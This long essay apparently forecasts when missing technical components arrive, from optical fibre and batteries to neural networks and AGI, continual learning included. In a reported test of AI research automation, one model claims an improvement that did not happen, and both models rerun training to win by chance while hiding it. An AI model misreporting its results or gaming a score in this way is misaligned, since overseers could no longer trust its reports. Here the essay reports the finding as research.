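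Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns, arrived more than a decade late. Developers in the late 1990s hoped to have it in factories by the mid-2000s, but for years the light source was far too dim, and volume production began only around 2019. In the meantime, manufacturers kept improving chips by putting water under the lenses of their older machines and printing a single layer in several passes.

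These are three well-known cases, so they do not give a success rate for the roadmap. They show that a whole industry could agree on a missing component and a target figure and still misjudge the date by between a couple of years and more than ten. The delay in lithography also shows that engineers could sometimes work around a red cell.

### Six signs that a component is near

The earlier cases suggest six signs to look for:

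- Engineers agree on a target figure.
- The physical limit is known and is better than the target.
- A sample or device already performs at the required level.
- Researchers can explain why earlier attempts failed.
- Measurements show steady progress towards the target.
- Several independent groups are working on the component by different methods.

To test the signs, the table lists scores for each of the five cases five years before its component became good enough (for the fuel cell, good enough for spacecraft). It also lists scores for four technologies that did not arrive when people expected them. A clear sign gets one point and a partial one gets half. The scores are rough judgements made with hindsight, and another scorer's totals could easily differ by a point.

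| Component and year scored | Target | Limit | Sample | Cause | Trend | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrived within about five years** | | | | | | | |
| Clear glass fibre, 1965 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Gallium nitride for blue LEDs, 1988 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| Safe anode for lithium batteries, 1980 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Electric car battery, 2010 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5½ |
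| Spacecraft fuel cell, 1960 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 3½ |
| **Did not arrive on time** | | | | | | | |
| Josephson computer chips, 1978 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 4½ |
| Fluoride glass fibre, about 1980 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 4 |
| Fuel cell for cars, 1999 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Solid-state lithium-metal battery, 2020 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 4½ |

The late or failed technologies average 4.5 points and the successful ones 2.9. The way the cases were chosen could explain this gap, so it doesn't show that the signs predict failure. People expected the four late or failed technologies to succeed, partly because of signs like these, and that is why they are in the table. The other five are there because they succeeded, whether or not anyone expected it. A fair test would need a list of components drawn up before the outcomes were known.

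### Why the promising cases came late

IBM spent much of the 1970s trying to build a computer from Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work at a few degrees above absolute zero. Single junctions switched much faster than the transistors of the day. But the computer also needed fast memory chips, which proved hard to make, and silicon was improving quickly. IBM ended the project in 1983 after deciding that the remaining advantage over silicon was too small. No general-purpose Josephson computer has come into wide use since, though IBM and others now use the junctions in quantum computers.

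A solid-state battery replaces the flammable liquid electrolyte with a solid. Its developers hope the solid will hold back dendrites, making a lithium metal anode safe. In 2018 Volkswagen and the American company QuantumScape said they aimed to have a production line by 2025. In September 2025 they showed solid-state cells powering a racing motorcycle, but at the end of that year QuantumScape was still supplying samples and no mass-market car used the cells. The French company Blue Solutions had sold solid lithium-metal batteries for vehicles since 2011, but these had to be kept hot to work, so they only partly demonstrated the technology for ordinary cars.

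Fluoride glass failed as a component because crystals kept forming in the fibre. The other three ran into problems that the earlier questions cover. The Josephson computer lacked a second component and had a fast-improving rival, the hydrogen car lacked a fuel network, and the solid-state battery had faults that appear only in a complete cell. The other questions therefore still need asking even when a technology scores high on the six signs.

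The successful cases scored low partly because of when they were scored. By mid-1969, a year before Corning's fibre, optical fibre had risen from 1½ points to 5, because engineers had a target, a measured sample and an explanation for the losses, and several groups were working on the problem. The blue LED would also score about 5 by late 1992, a year before Nichia's product. When a component is missing, most of the signs may appear only shortly before it arrives, so a low score is weak evidence that the wait will be long.

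None of the four late technologies had a sample that met the full requirement in the year scored. A forecaster who waited for such a sample before calling a component near would have avoided all four false alarms, but would have had only about 16 months' notice of Corning's fibre.

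## Try the questions on a finished wait in AI: neural networks

In 1989 a neural network could read handwritten postal codes, but most computer vision researchers adopted the method only after 2012. At the end of 2026, neural networks hold conversations, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Their wait is a useful test of the eight questions because it is over and because researchers disagreed at the time about what was missing.

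### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve *f*, called the activation function:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

In a network that recognizes digits, the inputs are the brightness of each pixel and the outputs are ten scores, one for each digit. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

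Training means adjusting the weights until the scores come out right. A program feeds in an example with a known answer, calculates the error *E*, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size, and ∂*E*/∂*w* is how fast the error changes with that weight. Backpropagation calculates all these slopes efficiently. It starts at the last layer and uses the chain rule from calculus to get each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it.

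*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that units in the middle layers come to represent useful features that nobody programmed in. The paper made backpropagation popular, but its authors did not discover the method, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the first version to 1963, which would make the wait 49 years instead of 26.

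### From digits to photographs

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network on 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits. The network used convolution, applying the same small feature detector at every position in the image. Because all copies of a detector share their weights, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights to learn. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4% of the test digits. Setting aside the least clear 9% of the handwritten digits reduced the error to 1%.

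The network could run on a slow computer because its images were only 16 pixels square. Communications of the ACM gives the same explanation for the success of other early networks, which looked at small windows of about 100 pixels. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a later system that banks used to read cheques. Like optical fibre in endoscopes, neural networks were earning money in one use while they were dormant in others.

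For most other tasks, researchers preferred rival methods such as the support vector machine, which sorts examples into classes. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, recalls in his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that the support vector machine needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory behind it.

In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled. Entrants got 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Their programs made five guesses for each test image, and the top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

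The Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights, with five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. It trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, Nvidia graphics cards sold for computer games. The team's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team averaged seven networks to get 15.3%, including two trained on extra ImageNet pictures, but one network alone got about 18%. The winning error had been about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, so the drop in 2012 equaled several years of progress at the earlier rate.

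The signs began before AlexNet. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* points out that convolutional networks running on graphics chips won a traffic sign contest in 2011, with half the error rate of people and a third that of the nearest rival program.

### Computing power, data or methods?

Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo list Hinton's four reasons for the long wait: labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong activation function. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton gave smaller figures, with data sets hundreds of times too small and computers thousands of times too slow. His estimates of the missing computing power therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand, even though he made them in hindsight.

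A rough calculation supports the larger figure for photographs. The 1989 network had 98,442 connections and was trained on 9,840 digits 30 times each, which takes about 29 billion multiplications, counting only the forward direction. AlexNet needed about 700 million multiplications per image and was trained on 1.2 million images about 90 times each. Its training therefore took 2.6 million times as many multiplications. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, training AlexNet would have taken about 20,000 years.

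This shows that computing power was necessary, but not that it was enough. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) came close to testing whether it was enough by running old methods on new hardware. The networks used plain backpropagation, an S-shaped activation function from the 1990s, simple random starting weights and no convolution. A graphics card ran the training 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. The best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%, beating the 0.39% record set by a more complicated method. Its training took nearly five days and would have taken about six months on the ordinary processor.

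Hinton's last two reasons therefore can't explain the wait in digit recognition, since the old starting weights and the old activation function worked. The experiment separates the effects of computing power and data less clearly, because the program used computing power to produce extra data. Before each pass, it rotated, stretched and bent the training images slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. This method works only when people know which distortions leave the correct answer unchanged.

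A 2022 reconstruction of an early version of the 1989 digit reader allows the opposite comparison, new methods on the old task. The original images are lost, so the test used similar ones. With the old methods, training took 90 seconds on a laptop, and the network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits. Newer methods cut the errors to 32, while the old methods with seven times as much data cut them to 54. Training with the newer methods would have taken only about 12 days on a 1989 workstation, so for small images they would have helped a great deal even then, if anybody had known them.

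AlexNet also depended on newer methods. Its activation function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A smaller test network learned about six times as fast with this function as with the older S-shaped curve, a valuable gain but tiny beside a gap of 2.6 million. The team also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Without it, the network fitted its training images too closely and did worse on new ones.

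Labelled data looks like a second missing component. AlexNet had about 120 times as many training examples as the 1989 network, and each example contained almost 600 times as many numbers. Nobody could have trained on ImageNet in 1989, but even in 2012 a network of AlexNet's size would have overfitted badly on 10,000 photographs. Other tasks needed less data. Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times that Hinton's students had used a relatively small data set to win a contest to find promising drug molecules.

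Computing power is therefore the best single answer. The lack of it also held back the other components, because researchers had little reason to collect a million labels they couldn't use, and could hardly discover what helps large networks without training any. Computing power had been getting cheaper for decades, so this wait looks more like gradual improvement reaching a threshold than a component suddenly arriving.

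### Chips built for games

Graphics chips, or GPUs, draw a game's moving images by doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks spend most of their time on this kind of arithmetic. An ordinary processor handles instructions largely in sequence and repeatedly waits for data from memory. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 processor cores in the early 2010s to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

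Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly worked in LISP and Prolog, languages that suited hand-written logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. GPUs were also hard to use because, as Cireşan and colleagues explain, programmers had to express any calculation as a series of drawing operations until 2007. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general programming language for its chips.

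Several groups built specialized computers for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but Hooker says too few people bought them to pay for new versions. Gamers bought enough GPUs to fund new versions of those, much as laptop buyers funded the development of the batteries later used in electric cars.

The luck of having GPUs may have ended the wait a decade or so early, but most of the 2.6-million-fold increase came from chips in general getting better. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40-fold gain is worth five to eight years of ordinary progress. It was worth more by then because ordinary processors were improving more slowly.

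Experience with one early parallel computer also suggests that the right kind of hardware was not enough. Thinking Machines launched its Connection Machine in 1985, and the company's founder told Web of Stories that people tried neural networks on it but that it was thousands of times too slow. Hooker gives a different account of the machine's purpose, describing it as designed for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks.

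Hooker admits that it is hard to know how a losing idea would have done on other hardware. Her best recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. If a method has failed only on chips built for its rival, that is weak evidence against it.

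### Who saw it coming

According to Hooker, a series of essays in the early 1980s argued from biology that neural networks would need hardware that did many things at once. Other researchers thought the computers were already good enough. Hans Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his teacher, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed human-level AI needed theoretical breakthroughs instead, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

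In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec treated computing power as the missing component. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it should take 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec extended the historical fall in computing costs and concluded that a $1,000 machine would reach this level before 2030.

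Moravec also argued that AI had progressed so little because its researchers had not benefited from faster computers. General computing power had grown 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about a million instructions a second, because budgets had shrunk and more groups shared the money.

His own dates had moved a long way by then.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | On what machine | Expected |
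|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, in a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

The hardware forecasts held up well. Supercomputers reached a trillion operations a second by 1998. In January 2025 Nvidia released a $1,999 graphics card (roughly $1,000 in 1998 money) that could do about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. These operations are less versatile than the instructions Moravec had in mind, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer, but the forecast was still impressively close for one made 27 years earlier.

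In 1978, Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* suggested that computers would reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". But by 1998 he expected them to match the last human skills, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, only within about half a century. His estimate of the computing power needed rose 100-fold between 1974 and 1998, so he could not reliably predict the date even with a reliable cost curve.

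Moravec also misjudged who would pay. He argued that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person when people were cheap, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. But in the same article he wrote that big computers could do the training and then copy the result to many smaller ones. Being able to copy the result makes an expensive training run worthwhile, and AI companies now train their largest models on many thousands of chips.

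Hinton was among the strongest believers in neural networks, but he too thought a competitive vision system would have to learn from unlabelled images. He argued in a talk abstract, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, that such a system would probably need about as many weights as the human visual system has connections, and no one could label enough images to train that many. AlexNet won with 60 million weights and labelled images. Language models did later learn mostly from unlabelled text, so he may have been right that learning from unlabelled data would be needed, but for language rather than vision.

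### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued from this history that methods which make good use of more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off while computing gets far cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

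The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolution because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also supply knowledge through labels and the choice of network. In his view, successful systems had only moved the human effort elsewhere. He added that chips were improving more slowly, so relying on ever more computing would become too expensive.

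The digit readers support both Sutton and Brooks. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that a network without built-in constraints would have had far too many weights to work on new digits. Twenty-one years later, Cireşan and colleagues dropped convolution and still beat the records of convolutional networks, as Sutton would expect. But they still used human knowledge to choose how to distort the images, which supports Brooks. Knowledge and computing power could partly replace each other, and knowledge helped most when computing power was scarce.

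Sutton's examples are also all problems on which more computing eventually worked, so they can't show how often it fails. Forecasters have the harder task of telling in advance which methods will keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Sutton doubts that today's language models are the right method, for reasons discussed in the next chapter.

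## Put the questions to AGI: what is said to be missing

Rich Sutton, who argued that methods that can make use of more computing power eventually outperform others, does not think today's language models are the right method. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, believes these models have already reached AGI. They are judging much the same systems, so part of their disagreement must be about what counts as AGI.

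### Ten abilities, added up in two ways

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure the gap. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

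| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Retrieval means recalling what a model learned in training, without making things up. Storage means taking in something new and keeping it, such as the plot of a film the user showed the model last weekend. Both models scored zero for storage because their weights stay fixed after training.

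The total is an average, so by this measure GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a weak-link claim. The next table applies three rules to the same scores, and the middle one is the CES function with equal weights and an elasticity of one half.

| Profile | Average | Elasticity of one half | Weakest ability alone |
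|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with half a point for storage | 58% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-5 with five points for storage | 62% | 53% | 30% |
| Perfect except for zero storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Six points for everything | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn about the fifth profile. They say a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing all ten scores instead of just the total.

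The weak-link rules are flawed too, because their results depend heavily on whether a score of zero means no ability at all. Raising the storage score from zero to half a point moves the middle column from 0% to 27%, although a user might hardly notice the difference. Test scores are also not measured quantities like decibels, and nobody has estimated how well one of these abilities makes up for another, so for now the choice between 57% and 0% is mostly an assumption.

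The weak-link rules also hide the progress between the two models. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on only one. A list of missing abilities made in 2023 would have included reasoning, sight, hearing and memory, and all but memory arrived at least in part within two and a half years. This record supports the view that the gaps close, but it would look the same if the easier gaps had simply closed first.

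Newer totals are hard to find. In August 2026 the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now far behind the best models. The forecaster Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4, an early 2026 model, to beat 57% when running with tools and stored notes, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also guessed, in *Do we already have AGI?*, that 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

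### Who thinks what is missing

Yann LeCun, whose network read handwritten digits in 1989, thinks AI may need more fundamental advances before it can model the physical world. The evidence for his view in 2025 was fairly good. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) cite a test of whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance. But they also report fast progress on a related test of spatial reasoning, where scores rose from 43.8% for a 2024 model to 70.8% for GPT-5, compared with 88.9% for people. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close both gaps.

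Sutton and Khurram Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any AI or simulator, so any model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. They say a system that stops learning when training ends therefore lacks something basic. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. He does not think the missing component is out of reach, and he calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, "totally curable".

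The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a more practical case that continual learning matters. Employees are valuable largely because they get better at a job by doing it, but a model with fixed weights starts each session where it started the last one. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

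Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has long argued that neural networks need to be supplemented with explicit symbols and rules. Today's systems do some of this by writing and running code, or by sending proofs to a checking program. The whole system can therefore have a component that the network lacks.

Adam Khoja, another co-author of the definition, thinks most gaps need only routine engineering. He thinks memory storage needs one "standard breakthrough", about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024 but smaller than the transformer design. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with no memory storage could score at most 90%, so passing 95% requires some progress on memory.

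A straight line through the two published totals, 27% and 57%, also passes 95% in late 2028. This agreement is weak support because a straight line fits any two points, and because none of the 30-point rise came from the ability Khoja considers hardest.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks present methods are almost enough. He argued in August 2025 that models already learn from the text in their context, and that companies could train them to do this better or let them update their weights along the way. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei and Patel largely agree on what models cannot do, but disagree about how much work it would take to fix.

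Brockman made his claim on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). It is hard to say what evidence would disprove such a claim.

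Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a more substantial argument for the same conclusion. He holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that people could ask the models to do almost anything. In his view, generality and skill are separate, and the early models were general but not very good. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) contrasts this view with those of two pioneers of the field. Joscha Bach says a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn than today's models do. Ben Goertzel says Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.

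Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is between these camps. In June 2026 he expected AGI in three to five years, and in October he told the Wall Street Journal two to three, which moved the implied date from 2029–2031 to 2028–2029. The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he saw hard problems ahead but no insurmountable ones, and that in April he had named computing power as the main bottleneck. Hassabis has more inside knowledge than most forecasters, but he also runs a company that sells AI.

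### How AGI differs from the five cases

The human brain does everything on the list using about 20 watts, which gives AGI an existence proof that none of the five technologies had at the start. But the brain is weaker evidence than the silica sample of 1969, because engineers could make fibre from silica, whereas nobody builds computers from neurons. Similarly, fireflies had always shown that efficient cold light was possible, but that did not help anyone make p-type gallium nitride. The brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence, but it doesn't show whether a language model running on graphics chips can.

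AGI has no agreed target figure. Todd compares four prominent definitions, which require an AI to match the typical skilled person, match human versatility across ten abilities, do nearly all cognitive tasks, or do most economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a fifth, reportedly considered by OpenAI and Microsoft, that requires an AI to be able to earn $100 billion in profit, but they object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions too.

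*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test proposed by Hassabis, in which developers would train an AI only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could derive Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity. Unlike Brockman's claim, this test has a definite answer. It also demands far more than a well-educated adult could do, since almost no physicist of the time derived those results. A system could plausibly fail the test and still do most office work, or pass it and still be unable to learn a new job.

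Nobody has calculated a physical limit for intelligence the way Maurer estimated scattering in glass. The brain shows that any such limit is no lower than human level, at least for brains. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, while a single data-centre graphics chip can draw about 1,000. But a system could use far more than 20 watts and still be generally intelligent.

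Substitution is much easier than it was with glass. Long contexts, searchable notes and small add-on sets of weights can all partly stand in for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive to run, overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They designed their tests to look for each underlying ability, so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another.

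Scoring each ability separately is sensible for diagnosis, but it could mislead a forecaster. A target for the battery anode alone would have wrongly ruled out graphite. Similarly, an AI with a low memory score might still do a year's work well with excellent notes. A better test is whether the AI can do the job. If models with notes keep getting better at longer jobs, memory storage may be valuable without being an enabling component.

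Employers compare an AI with a person who uses AI, and that person gets better with every new model. Petrol cars, the electric car's rival, gained from batteries in a similar way when they adopted the electric starter. A person without AI should be easier to match than the petrol car was, because people do not get much cleverer from year to year.

The system for delivering a better model to users is mostly in place. The model can reach existing customers through the same website, whereas a hydrogen car needs filling stations. When OpenAI announced Astra, it expected to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. The company had earlier slowed the release to test the model's hacking abilities, so safety work may cause more delay than distribution. Computing power could also limit how many people can use a very capable system at first.

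### The evidence for gradual improvement

If nothing is missing, capabilities should follow a measurable trend, and several do. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026. It doubled every four or five months. If that continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, a year and a half after the early 2026 estimate.

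This trend could help settle the argument about memory. Work that takes a person an hour rarely requires learning anything lasting, but a month's work usually does. Progress should therefore slow somewhere between the two if models need a real memory, but not if notes are good enough. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurement is getting harder just as it becomes most informative. A success rate of one half is also too low for much real work.

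Results on particular tasks remain uneven. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which published this result, also reports that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning more than 90% of games at its basic level.

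Better algorithms account for much of the overall trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much computing power to reach the same level of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically guessed. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

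Five improvements a year that each cut the computing needed by 30% would produce a sixfold yearly gain, so the gain does not require a breakthrough every year. As with lithium-ion cells, the steady trend suggests that researchers have been finding replacement components regularly.

But efficiency measures how few resources developers need to reach a level already reached. Lead–acid batteries could have become six times cheaper every year without taking a car 200 miles. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A model with no lasting memory can have an excellent loss, so developers cannot tell from a smooth fall in loss whether memory is missing.

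*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AGI rest more on beliefs about how technology develops than on facts about the systems. One of its examples is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology levels off but expects a successor to arrive in time to keep the overall curve rising. This happened when fibre replaced copper under the Atlantic, but not with fluoride glass, or with electric cars for most of a century.

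### Can AI find its own missing component?

AI might be able to help invent whatever components it lacks, which optical fibre could not do when it needed chemists to purify silica. If AI can, then how long earlier technologies waited for missing components is a poor guide to how long AGI will take.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen this method.

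Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if you ignore how much its method slowed down training, apparently by adapting older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 reported that it did. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and disclosed little or none of this in their write-ups. A human would therefore have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit.

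Newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so having the idea was not the only difficulty. This was one task with one comparison method, and Owen and Bye say models from a year earlier would have done far worse. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two unpublished papers. Agents had six days to answer each paper's main question and did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

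In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up a method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. In December an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample.

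Much of the difference comes from how results are checked. A proof-checking program will reject a false proof however many times it is submitted. Training experiments are noisy, so a useless method sometimes looks good. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem also wastes little effort. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372. A 9% success rate is very useful when a program can help discard the failures.

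Suppose an AI also had a 9% chance of finding a useful training method in each attempt. If the attempts were independent, 25 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success. At Epoch's budget per attempt, they would take 75,000 chip-hours, which a large AI company could easily supply. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, as the laboratories that failed with gallium nitride did, so the true chance would be lower. The company would also have to recognise the success among 25 confidently written reports.

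AI already speeds up research that people direct. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* looks at a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants credit AI with helping on four recent improvements, but people made the deeper advances, such as a new way of adjusting the model's weights that cut training time by 21%. In another case, an AI system made a piece of chip code more than 15% faster than the best human version, and experts described its approach as similar to theirs but better executed.

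The effect may be larger inside companies, but outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR credited AI with about 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because faster researchers also need more computing power to test their ideas. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI quadruples labour while computing stays the same, progress roughly doubles. It quadruples only if the company also quadruples its computing.

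AI is most likely to find a missing component that has a quick, reliable test. Better memory may have no such test. Showing that a system has learned a job over three months without losing its earlier skills takes a long experiment, and a system with good notes could produce much the same result without better memory.

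## Put the questions to AGI: is learning from experience near

Continual learning is the component that researchers most often say AI lacks. Developers are trying to supply it either by letting a model's weights change while people are using it, or by leaving the weights alone and helping the model keep and use notes. Most of the measurable progress in 2026 came from using notes.

### Why the weights stay fixed

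An AI company adjusts a model's weights during training, then freezes them and gives every user the same model. When a chatbot remembers a user's job, a program has stored the fact in a separate database and added it to the model's input, as the news site Transformer explains.

Freezing the weights stops users from teaching the model to be abusive. It also keeps safety tests done before release relevant. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that such tests may not be valid for a model that keeps changing.

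The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, which research published in 1989 showed in small networks, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

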